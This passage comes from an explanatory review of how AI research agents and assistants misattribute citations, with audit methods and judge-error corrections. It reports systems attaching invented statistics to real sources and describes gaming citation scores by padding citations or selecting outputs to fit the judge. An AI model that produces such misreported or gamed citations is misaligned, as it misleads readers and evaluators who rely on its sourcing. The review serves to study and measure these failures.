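| Contextual alignment | Average the final activations of all document tokens, weighted by the attention each receives. Then take the cosine similarity with the final activations of the source number. | Higher in the 3B model, mixed in the 8B model |
| Attention to the first token | Take the share of attention that goes to the very first token of the input. | Higher in both |
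| Parametric force | Take the length of the feed-forward update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. | Higher in both |
| Pathway alignment | Take the cosine similarity between the attention update and the feed-forward update. | Higher in the 3B model, mixed in the 8B model |

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first token matters because models often direct attention there, and Dassen and colleagues think this helps the models combine information before writing the citation.

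The result for parametric force is surprising because correct citations came with larger feed-forward updates, whereas earlier work had blamed unsupported statements on too much reliance on memory. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge confirms what it reads, but the experiment can't rule out that well-known facts are easier to cite correctly.

A classifier using all four scores did better than earlier methods of the same kind but was still far from reliable. For the 8B model, it rated a random bad citation as more suspicious than a random good one about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It caught 69% of the bad citations, but only 33% of the citations it flagged were bad. For the 3B model, 48% of the flagged citations were bad. Checking flagged citations would find bad ones at less than twice the rate of checking citations at random.

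The scores are also weak at detecting cross-source errors, because contextual alignment pools the tokens of all the documents and none of the other scores compares the cited document with the rest. In the two-trial example, the model could draw heavily on trial B's report when generating a marker that points to trial A's, and contextual alignment could still be high. The classifier may catch some wrong-source citations, but it can't identify the right document.

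### Larger and newer models

Studies that look inside a model need access to its activations, so they mostly use open models, many of which are small. Somewhat larger models can easily handle lists as short as those in *Legible Failures*. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model that Ravulapalli and colleagues tested, answered 98% of the questions correctly. The three mechanisms in *Mixing Mechanisms* were present in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and in the Qwen family the positional signal was more effective in larger models. Current commercial models may use the same mechanisms more reliably, or use different ones.

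Tests that look only at outputs can include commercial models. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, used sentences that attach two person-verb pairs to one noun: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Several large open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, regularly made mistakes about who prepared or consumed what. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly most consistently. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were nearly perfect. A research summary might compress results similarly ("trials A and B found effects of 0.10 and 0.60, respectively"), though Bogdan and Lindsey didn't test such sentences.

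The order of the documents also seems to matter less than it used to. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In English, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. They also report that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering. But they scored answers, not citations, and no other document contained a competing answer. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) examines how much of each document gets into a summary, not which document gets the credit.

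Models have more trouble pointing to the right evidence when they have several documents. In *CiteVQA* (2026), a test of whether models can locate the evidence for their answers, the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B found 64.4% of the relevant pages when it had one document and 50.5% when it had several. Over the whole test, GPT-5.2 found 69.3% and the Gemini 3 models more than 87%. Any failure to find the right page lowers these scores, including a citation to the wrong page of the right document, so they don't isolate wrong-source errors.

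*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that recent systems attach real results to the wrong origin. The researchers examined papers written by AI agents that run their own experiments, and checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of them by hand. Roughly four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support were in the agent's own files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. The agents were working with result files rather than other people's documents, so this figure doesn't measure how often systems credit a claim to the wrong document. It also doesn't show where the errors began. The model may have paired a number with the wrong experiment while writing the paper, or the number may have been mislabeled at an earlier step.

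## Where in the process the errors enter

A claim can lose its source when a deep research system condenses web pages, writes notes on them, or assembles the notes into a report.

In one case, Hirsch and colleagues traced a claim about pension funds through Nvidia's AI-Q. A researcher agent wrote in its notes that, according to a 2023 OECD survey, public pension reserve funds hold about 9% of their portfolios in infrastructure. It cited the OECD document, which doesn't support the figure. The 9% came from other documents in the agent's input. The orchestrator repeated the figure, the citation and the attribution to the OECD survey in the final report. Because it copied the note accurately, the error can be found only by comparing the note with the documents the researcher agent had read.

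### Testing one agent at a time

Hirsch and colleagues therefore test each agent against its own inputs. They assume that the inputs are true and correctly cited, so an agent that accurately repeats another agent's mistake passes. For each sentence that needs a citation, an LLM judge goes through five steps:

1. Find all the passages in the inputs that support the sentence, and copy them word for word. If they don't fully support it even together, the error is a hallucination.
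2. Identify which citations belong to each passage.
3. Set aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
4. Identify which citations belong to the sentence itself.
5. If the sentence has no citations, the error is uncited output. Otherwise, keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence too. If these don't support it, the error is insufficient citations.

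The judge stops at the first error, so a sentence gets only one label. Suppose the notes contain "Trial A found an effect of 0.10 [1]" and "Trial B found an effect of 0.60 [2]", and the orchestrator writes "One trial found an effect of 0.60 [1]". The notes support the sentence, and the supporting passage has a citation, so the sentence reaches step 5, where it fails because the passage cites source 2 and the sentence cites source 1.

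The judge uses a simpler test for extracts that an agent copies from a page. It checks whether the page supports the extract as it stands, because taking a passage out of context can change its meaning.

The judge agreed with human labels 76% of the time, for a kappa of 0.62, only somewhat below the 0.71 between two people who labelled the same sentences independently. It also picked the same supporting passages as the annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences. Because the judge disagrees with the human labels about one time in four, only large differences between agents are credible.

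### Where wrong-source errors fall

None of the four labels means "wrong source", so no single figure in the study gives the rate of cross-source misattribution.

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Unsupported claims, and probably most wrong-source wording and blended claims |
| Uncited input reliance | Claims that had already lost their source when the agent received them |
| Uncited output | Missing citations |
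| Insufficient citations | Wrong-source citations and incomplete citations |

A report on how central banks manage their reserves contains a clear wrong-source citation. The orchestrator cited a World Bank survey for the average durations of two kinds of portfolio, about 10 and 27 months, but the researcher's note had cited a different World Bank document for both figures.

The same label also covers sentences that only need one more citation. If a note cites both trial B's report and a review for the effect of 0.60, but the final report cites only trial B's report, step 5 discards the note's passage and the sentence fails, even though its one citation is correct.

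Claims credited to the wrong source would mostly count as hallucinations. "Trial A found an effect of 0.60" fails at step 1 because nothing in the notes supports it, although the number is real. The hallucination label can also include claims that the cited source supports, because the judge checks only what the agent received. In one report, the orchestrator added details about Japanese consumers that weren't in its inputs, but the article it cited discussed some of them.

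### From pages to notes

Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit on 20 research questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent for each question. The table gives the share of sentences or extracts with at least one of the errors above.

| System and agent | Model | Main input | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q searcher, extracts | Tavily search service | One page | 3.8% |
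| AI-Q searcher, summaries | Tavily search service | Top three results of a search | 62.0% |
| AI-Q planner | GPT-5.2 | Search extracts and summaries | 22.0% |
| AI-Q researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | Search extracts and summaries | 70.8% |
| AI-Q orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | Researchers' notes and the plan | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent searcher, extracts | GPT-5 nano | One page | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent searcher, summaries | GPT-5 nano | One page | 0.9% |
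| MS-Agent researcher | GPT-5 mini | Summaries and extracts | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent reporter | GPT-5 mini | Researchers' notes and findings | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | GPT-5 | The reporter's draft | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit searcher, summaries | gpt-oss-20b | One page | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | gpt-oss-20b | Search results and pages | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | Researchers' answers and page summaries | 92.5% |

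Agents that worked from one page made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases, but AI-Q's search summaries, which cover just three pages at a time, had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

The test detects claims that the retrieved pages don't support, including blends. It can't detect a citation to the wrong page, because it credits every sentence in these summaries with all the pages behind the summary, so the 62.0% figure isn't the share of sentences that mixed up their sources. One summary stated that a US Space Force office would share its tracking data with NASA and others, which none of the retrieved pages said. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached the pages' addresses, and a softened version reached the final report with citations to real articles. Someone checking that report would find a real source that doesn't contain the claim, as in the pension example, but here there is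 no correct source to find.

Hirsch and colleagues caution that agents in different roles often use different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task. AI-Q's planner and researcher show how much the model could matter. They receive the same kinds of input, but the planner, which uses a much stronger model, made mistakes in 22.0% of sentences and the researcher in 70.8%. (The comparison flatters the planner a little, because its plans don't need citations and the test doesn't penalise it for leaving them out.)

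TrajectoryKit uses the same model throughout, but its error rate rises from 14.9% for one-page summaries to 50.0% for researchers and 92.5% for the orchestrator, so the model can't be the whole explanation. In MS-Agent, the smallest model had the lowest error rate, apparently because it did the easiest task. Researchers and orchestrators also write longer and freer text than a page summary, so the number of sources is only one of several differences.

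Citation errors also depend on how much of each page an agent is given. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested a small model that ran on a laptop and wrote cited briefs from research papers. When the model was given the first 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper instead of the first 400, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%. The gain was similar with a second automatic judge. The longer extracts reach further past the title and abstract, so the gain may come from which part of the paper the model receives as well as how much. Chaganti didn't check whether another paper supported the failed claims, so some may be wrong-source citations and others unsupported claims.

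### From notes to the final report

To trace the agent mistakes that reach the final report, Hirsch and colleagues first look for sentences in it that need a citation but have no cited source supporting them. For each sentence, they then apply the five-step test to the orchestrator. If it fails, they attribute the error to the orchestrator and stop. If it passes, they find the agents that wrote the passages supporting the sentence and repeat the test on them. They continue until an agent fails or they reach a web page.

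| System | Sentences with a supporting citation (citation recall) | Origin of the traced errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% |

AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, even though it made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences, less than half the researcher's rate.

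First, the orchestrator writes every sentence of the report, while many sentences in the notes are never used. About 41 in 100 sentences in AI-Q's reports lacked a supporting citation. The orchestrator failed its own test on about 31 in 100, so it would account for most of the errors even if the researchers were much less reliable.

Second, the orchestrator is worse at citation than its overall error rate suggests. Hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's mistakes but only 31% of the orchestrator's. Multiplying the remaining shares by the overall error rates gives citation errors in about 21% of the orchestrator's sentences and about 15% of the researcher's.

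Third, the tracing works backwards and stops at the first failure it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator. A wrong verdict from the judge at this stage also ends the search too early.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, instead traced chains of errors back to the earliest one. They divided each run into three equal stages. In the deep research products from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first stage. In an open-source system from Salesforce, more than 40% of errors occurred in the last stage. These counts include bad plans and unsupported claims as well as misattributions, and the team deliberately chose questions that tend to produce errors. The results are compatible with those of Hirsch and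 colleagues, who looked for the last agent that failed rather than the first mistake in a chain.

Some independent evidence suggests that the final steps are risky in themselves. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the harmful steps in 2,790 runs by research agents. The agents searched often but seldom made errors in doing so, while their error rates were much higher when they decided on an answer and wrote it up. However, these agents were answering short questions, and the errors included any mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the answer.

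The 84.7% also includes errors other than wrong-source citations. About 48% of the errors that started with AI-Q's orchestrator were missing citations, and about 30% were hallucinations. The remaining 22% or so includes wrong-source citations, incomplete citations, and claims from uncited notes. An unknown number of the hallucinations may also involve wrong-source wording or blended claims.

The other two systems failed differently. MS-Agent's orchestrator errors were almost all citation errors, partly because it left internal note codes in its reports. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attributed an invented but precise statistic to a real source.

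### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages that the notes cited. This removed one step of rewriting and gave the orchestrator the system's most reliable material. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations. They tested each change separately on 50 questions. In the table, citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to.

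| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 percentage points with almost no effect on report quality. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so the gains could partly be due to chance, though the comparison is probably somewhat more reliable than the standard errors suggest because all versions answered the same questions. Using extracts also raised precision by 6.5 points. This is the most convincing result about wrong sources, because precision drops when a citation points to the wrong document but not when a citation is missing.

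The added instruction seems to have worked mainly by reducing missing citations, which fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. All citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation errors, including wrong-source citations, grew from about 22% to about 47%. Total errors didn't fall nearly enough to explain this growth, so their number rose too. The instruction may have led the orchestrator to attach a wrong or incomplete citation to some sentences it would otherwise have left uncited.

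### Asking about one paper or several

In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI assistants handle several papers in one request. They used ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their web interfaces. In one task, the assistant got a list of titles and had to return each paper's bibliographic details. In another, it got links to papers and had to judge whether each paper supported a claim.

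A request counted as a failure if even one item was wrong or missing, so the failure rate would rise with the number of papers even if the assistant handled each paper equally well. The last column shows the estimated size of this effect, assuming the items fail independently at the rate implied by the three-paper requests.

| Task | Model | Failures with 3 papers | Failures with 10 papers | Expected with 10 papers |
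|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic details | GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 7% |
| Bibliographic details | GPT-5 | 9% | 78% | 27% |
| Bibliographic details | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% | 10% |
| Judging claims | GPT-4o | 18% | 63% | 48% |
| Judging claims | GPT-5 | 12% | 72% | 35% |
| Judging claims | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 54% | 40% |

The assistants got worse at handling each paper, especially at finding bibliographic details. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, much of the rise in errors on the claim task comes from the scoring rule.

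Many of the failures were missing entries or invented identifiers rather than mix-ups between papers. GPT-5 mostly returned too few entries, though it succeeded when given the same papers one at a time. Gemini always returned the requested number of entries, but 35% of its answers to ten-paper requests contained an invented identifier that led to a different paper.

A model may draw on other sources even when it is asked about only one paper. In a third task, the assistants had to extract five details, such as a table caption, from a single paper, and they got at least one wrong in 72–91% of cases. Wu and colleagues found that the wrong captions came from related web pages, such as a blog post that paraphrased the paper's table. This is cross-source misattribution, although the researchers didn't count how often it happened. The assistants' searches often fetched several times as many pages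 as the request named.

When the researchers instead gave the models the full text of three papers, failures in the claim task fell from 12–18% to 1–3%. The models had more of the right text and less of the wrong text, so it isn't clear which change helped more. GPT-5 also extracted the details correctly in 88–92% of cases when it worked as an agent with up to ten steps to search and read. The quick search in the web product was probably a bigger problem than the model.

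### More searching and more documents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, varied how much two newer models could search before writing a report. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of citations whose source supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages. For GPT-5.4, more than half of the drop came between 2 and 10 calls.

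Onweller and colleagues suggest that models conflate facts from different sources when they have too many to combine. That would fit the pattern, but they checked each claim only against its cited page, so their results don't show whether one of the other pages supported it. Their method could also exaggerate the decline. It assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a report with longer stretches between citations could score worse even if each citation fits the sentence beside it.

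An earlier study found a much smaller effect. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, asked five models of that time to summarise what 2 to 10 news articles or conversations said about a topic. They checked each bullet point in the summaries against a list of the points in the documents. Going from 2 to 10 documents changed the share of wrong bullet points by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With more documents, though, the summaries left out more of the relevant points.

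That result is little evidence about whether models credit the right source, because the summaries had no citations and a bullet point counted as correct whichever of the ten documents it came from. When Belem and colleagues checked two-document summaries by hand, most of the errors they found were bullet points that were too generic or ignored the instructions, for instance by straying from the topic.

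### Longer outputs

More sources usually mean a longer report, and length itself may cause errors. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had small models summarise one document at a time. They divided each summary into fifths and scored each part from 0 to 1 for how well the document supported it. In long summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the first fifth scored 0.73–0.77 and the last 0.58–0.69, depending on document length. Summaries written by people didn't show the same decline. Belem and colleagues also found that bullet points near the end of a summary tended to be less accurate.

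A Mistral model of similar size showed no consistent drop, so the decline isn't universal. There was only one source, so confusion between sources can't explain the decline. A study comparing short reports from few sources with long reports from many therefore can't attribute the whole difference to the number of sources.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by having Llama summarise sections of the document separately and then merge the summaries. The gap between the last fifth and the average of the rest shrank from 10.3 to 2.0 percentage points. With several documents, the merging step would also have to keep each summary's source label, a task AI-Q's orchestrator often got wrong.

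## Measuring how often claims go to the wrong source

Hirsch and colleagues gave wrong-source and incomplete citations the same label, and Onweller and colleagues compared each claim only with the page it cited, so neither study gives a rate for wrong-source citations. To measure that rate, an audit has to take every claim that its cited source doesn't support and look for support in the other sources.

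### The procedure

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Pair each claim with each source cited for it.
3. Test whether the source supports the claim.
4. Test every failed pair against the other sources in the set. If one of them supports the claim, the pair is a wrong-source citation. If none does, it is an unsupported claim.

Splitting the text can introduce errors. Nobody can check "It found an effect of 0.60" without knowing which trial "it" refers to, so whoever splits the text has to fill in the name, and may fill in the wrong one. The audit would then record an error that the original text didn't contain. *Attributable by Construction* warns of this risk, and also that too much added context can make a claim impossible to verify. Its system keeps a verbatim quotation next to each rewritten claim, and an audit can do the same.

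The auditor should test each finding without naming its supposed source ("a trial found an effect of 0.60") and record a wrong name separately, as wrong-source wording. Otherwise, the auditor would classify "Trial A found an effect of 0.60" as unsupported in step 4 and miss the swapped source.

Ordinary software can pair claims with citations. Onweller and colleagues' parser reads the report's formatting and expands a range such as [1-3] into three citations. It also applies each citation to the uncited sentences before it, so the resulting failure rates aren't directly comparable with those of an audit that ties each citation only to its own sentence.

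A valid comparison, such as "The larger trial found the smaller effect [1][2]", fails step 3 when the auditor checks it against each source alone. If a claim with several citations fails this way, the auditor should check it against the cited sources together before counting a failure.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the closest published equivalent of step 4 in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, though they use it to repair citations, not to count errors. When a cited passage fails the entailment test, their software ranks the other passages by how well their words match the claim, tests the top one, and moves the citation there if it passes. Word matching found the right passage about as well as the best language model they tried. However, word matching can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it,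 so the second entailment test is essential. An audit should also test more than the top passage, or it will count a wrong-source citation as unsupported whenever the right passage isn't ranked first.

People who search by hand need to look for paraphrases as well as exact words. Hirsch and colleagues also told their annotators to check the list of source titles, because a model can take a fact from a title alone.

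### A worked example

Suppose an audit of several reports produces 200 claim–citation pairs.

| Result | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited source supports the claim | 160 | 80% | |
| Only another source in the set supports it | 14 | 7% | 35% |
| No source in the set supports it | 26 | 13% | 65% |

Step 3 of the audit gives only the failure rate, which is 20%. Step 4 divides the 40 failures into 14 claims that need a different citation and 26 that need rewriting or deleting.

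Wrong-source citations make up 7% of all pairs and 35% of failures. The first figure helps a reader decide how far to trust a citation, and the second helps an editor estimate what share of failures a new citation would fix. A study should give both, because the second figure alone doesn't show how common the error is. A system with 2 wrong-source citations among 6 failures in 200 pairs would have nearly the same share of failures (33%) but a wrong-source rate of only 1%.

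Step 4 gives an LLM judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the pairs it should reject, and there are four other sources. If its mistakes were independent, it would find false support for an unsupported claim 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). With 19 other sources, that would rise to about 86%. The real figures should be lower, since many sources don't discuss the claim and are easy to reject. Sources on the same question are harder to reject, so a person should confirm any support the judge finds in step 4.

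### Citation recall and precision

Many studies instead report citation recall and citation precision. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced automatic versions of both scores with ALCE, a benchmark in which models answer questions from 100-word passages. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement.

Let T(*sources*, *s*) be 1 if the sources, joined into one text, establish statement *s*, and 0 if they don't. Gao and colleagues used a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained to judge entailment, to calculate T. For a statement *s* that cites the set of sources *C*:

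- Citation recall is 1 if *C* contains at least one source and T(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The score for a text is the average over its statements.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if T(*c*, *s*) = 0 and T(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations don't need it.
- Citation precision is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. The score for a text is the average over its citations.

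Under these rules, a writer can cite two sources that each support a statement without penalty. But a citation that supports only part of a statement scores 0 if the other citations together support the whole statement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty is unfair, and attribute it to the lack of a model that could detect partial support.

The table shows the scores applied to the two trials. It also includes a pooled check, which ignores the sentence's markers and compares the sentence with all the sources at once.

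| Sentence | Pooled check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial found an effect of 0.60 [2]. | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| One trial found an effect of 0.60 [1]. | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| One trial found an effect of 0.60 [1][2]. | Pass | 1 | 1/2 |
| Trial A found an effect of 0.60 and trial B 0.10 [1][2]. | Pass if the judge misses the swap | 1 if the judge misses the swap | 1 if the judge misses the swap |
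| The benefit lasted five years [2]. | Fail | 0 | 0 |

The wrong-source citation in the second row and the unsupported claim in the last row have the same recall and precision, so these scores can't show how often claims go to the wrong source, however accurate the judge is.

A pooled check compares each sentence with all the sources together, so it passes a sentence whose only fault is that it cites the wrong one. It is a reasonable way to look for invented content. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) note in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* that two evaluation tools, RAGAS and ARES, work at this level. A high score from such a tool therefore isn't evidence that the citations are right.

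The sentence with the crossed findings is harder to catch. A perfect judge would reject it, but a real one may accept it because all its names and numbers appear in the joined text. If the retrieved passages contain only "the effect was 0.60" and don't name the trial, nothing in them contradicts the sentence. ALCE puts each passage's title above its text, which helps. If the judge misses the swap, precision won't catch it either, because neither report supports the whole sentence alone, so both citations look necessary. Splitting the sentence and testing each half against one report at a time makes the error much easier to detect.

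The easiest way to inflate recall is to pad citations with extra sources. If a claim wrongly cites source 1, adding a supporting source 2 raises its recall from 0 to 1, although the wrong citation remains. Precision still counts that citation as an error, so neither score means much without the other. *Attributable by Construction* measures the effect of padding alone by adding the second-best document to every citation, whether or not it supports the claim. A system that finds several sources that do support its claims should do better than this baseline.

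A system can also score well by fitting its output to the judge. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 percentage points but recall measured by human annotators by only 4.6. An audit should therefore use a different judge from the one the system uses to check its own output.

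### How often judges are wrong

Gao and colleagues compared their entailment model with human annotators. The model detected 82.3% of the statements with insufficient citations and 75.6% of the irrelevant citations. About a third of the citations it labeled irrelevant were relevant.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven datasets of human judgments in *AttributionBench* to test such models more widely. Even GPT-3.5 with extra training on this task reached only about 80% on macro-F1, a score that weights supported and unsupported claims equally. They also examined 321 mistakes by a version of GPT-3.5 without the extra training. In 66% of them, the model had missed a detail such as a number, name or date, or had failed to make a simple inference. For example, it accepted a claim that a party leader had become a traitor, when the source described him as having fallen out of favour with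 the regime. This weakness matters a great deal for detecting wrong-source errors, because two swapped findings may differ only in a name or a number.

Another 26.8% of the mistakes arose because the annotators had seen a whole web page while the judge model was given only an extract. The judge and the people who check it should therefore get the same text. Stricter prompts didn't help much because they mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

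Newer judges are better at catching errors but still reject many good citations. Leung and colleagues tested eight of them on 624 pairs of claims and cited sources from one long report, after altering about 60% of the claims. The judges rejected roughly 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as crediting a statement to the wrong person, and nearly all claims that were the opposite of the truth. But they rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the citations that supported their claims. More expensive judges weren't reliably better, and the differences in the judges' overall scores on whether a source supports a claim were within the margin of error.

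The benchmark doesn't cover the wrong-source errors that are hardest to spot. None of its 19 kinds of alteration moves a citation to another source on the same topic. One kind links a claim to a real page about something else, but that should be easier to spot than citing trial A's report for a finding from trial B.

Agreement between two AI judges is not enough to make their labels trustworthy. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items from AttributionBench. The models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Some of the disagreement may be due to the human labels, because the annotators sometimes relied on text outside the extracts.

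Ding and colleagues also found that a cheaper entailment model was the best of eight automatic scorers on short claims from one dataset but hardly better than chance on long answers from another. They recommend testing any scorer on a human-labelled sample of the material it will score.

The choice of judge can change the result several-fold. Goo and colleagues had five judges assess the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the judges also flagged largely different citations, with an agreement of 0.27 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Changing the judge could therefore change which pairs reach step 4 as well as how many.

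### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

If an auditor knows how often a judge is wrong, a formula can correct the failure rate. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which here is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good pairs that it passes. The flagged pairs consist of real failures that the judge caught and good pairs that it rejected by mistake:

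observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Papers differ on which outcome they call positive, so auditors should check this before they copy a paper's numbers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats a failure as the positive outcome, as this section does. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat a correct answer as positive, so their sensitivity is this section's specificity.

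In the worked example, the judge flagged 20% of the pairs. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true failure rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%. There were about 35 real failures, compared with the 40 pairs flagged. The judge caught about 32 of them, missed 3 or 4, and wrongly flagged about 8 good pairs. The rate this judge reports is too high when the true failure rate is below one third and too low when it is above that.

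Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, which adds to the uncertainty. If they came from 100 human-labelled failures and 100 human-labelled good pairs, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 26% for the true rate. Labelling more good pairs would narrow that range more than labelling more failures, because most pairs in the audit are good and a small error in specificity affects all of them.

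The interval also treats the pairs as independent, although one badly written report may contain many related errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when it used a judge to find similar comments in peer reviews. It recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of whole papers and new values for the judge's error rates. A citation audit could resample whole reports in the same way.

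The correction is of little use with a poor judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.25 flags 79% of pairs. The corrected rate is 18%, but if the specificity is really 0.30, it is 33%. For the judge in the worked example, a five-point drop in specificity to 0.90 would change the corrected rate only from 17.6% to 12.5%.

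A judge's error rates on one dataset can be badly misleading on another. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, Goo and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrongly rejected 54% of the pairs in which the source supported the claim. At that rate, it would flag at least 54% of the citations in any text, even if every citation were correct. But none of the five judges, including GPT-4o, flagged more than about 18% of the citations in the AI-written answers. GPT-4o must have rejected a far smaller share of good citations there, and using its SciFact error rates in the formula would give a negative failure rate.

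The labelled pairs should therefore come from the same kind of text as the audit. They should also use the same unit, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out in a study of judges that check AI transaction agents. A sensitivity measured on whole sentences can't correct a failure rate for atomic claims. The same paper shows that the formula doesn't help when a judge reports no failures, because the reported rate is 0% whether the text is perfect or the judge misses every failure.

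Goo and colleagues limit the number of missed failures instead of correcting the rate. Their judge scores each pair by how likely the source is to support the claim. To catch at least 90% of failures, they choose a cut-off high enough to include about 90% of the scores from a set of human-labelled failures. With 99 labelled failures, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score, and the software flags every new citation at or below it. A new failure then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, provided it is of the same kind as the labelled ones. The method doesn't limit how many good citations the software also flags.

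These corrections apply to all failures together, so none of them gives the wrong-source rate directly. In the worked example, the 8 or so good pairs among the 40 flagged could be in either the group of 14 or the group of 26. With so few pairs, the simplest solution is for a person to read all 40, remove the false alarms and confirm the right source for the rest. The wrong-source rate could still be slightly too low, since 3 or 4 failures remain hidden among the 160 pairs that passed. Swaps may be overrepresented among these, because a judge is most likely to accept a wrong source when it is a report on the same question.

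## What audits of search and research assistants found

Most audits of AI search and research tools either stop checking a claim once its citation fails or compare each claim with all the cited sources at once. Neither design can measure how often these tools credit claims to the wrong source, but the results show how often citations fail and where wrong-source errors could go undetected.

### Deep research reports

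The search-depth experiment was a side test in the audit that Onweller and colleagues published in May 2026. In the main comparison, 14 models wrote cited reports on questions from a set of 130. Each model worked as a research agent with web search inside the team's own software, so the results don't cover the deep research products that OpenAI or Google sell.

The team tested whether each cited link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. An LLM judge did the second and third tests, and the team calibrated it for the third by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. The table shows half of the models.

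| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
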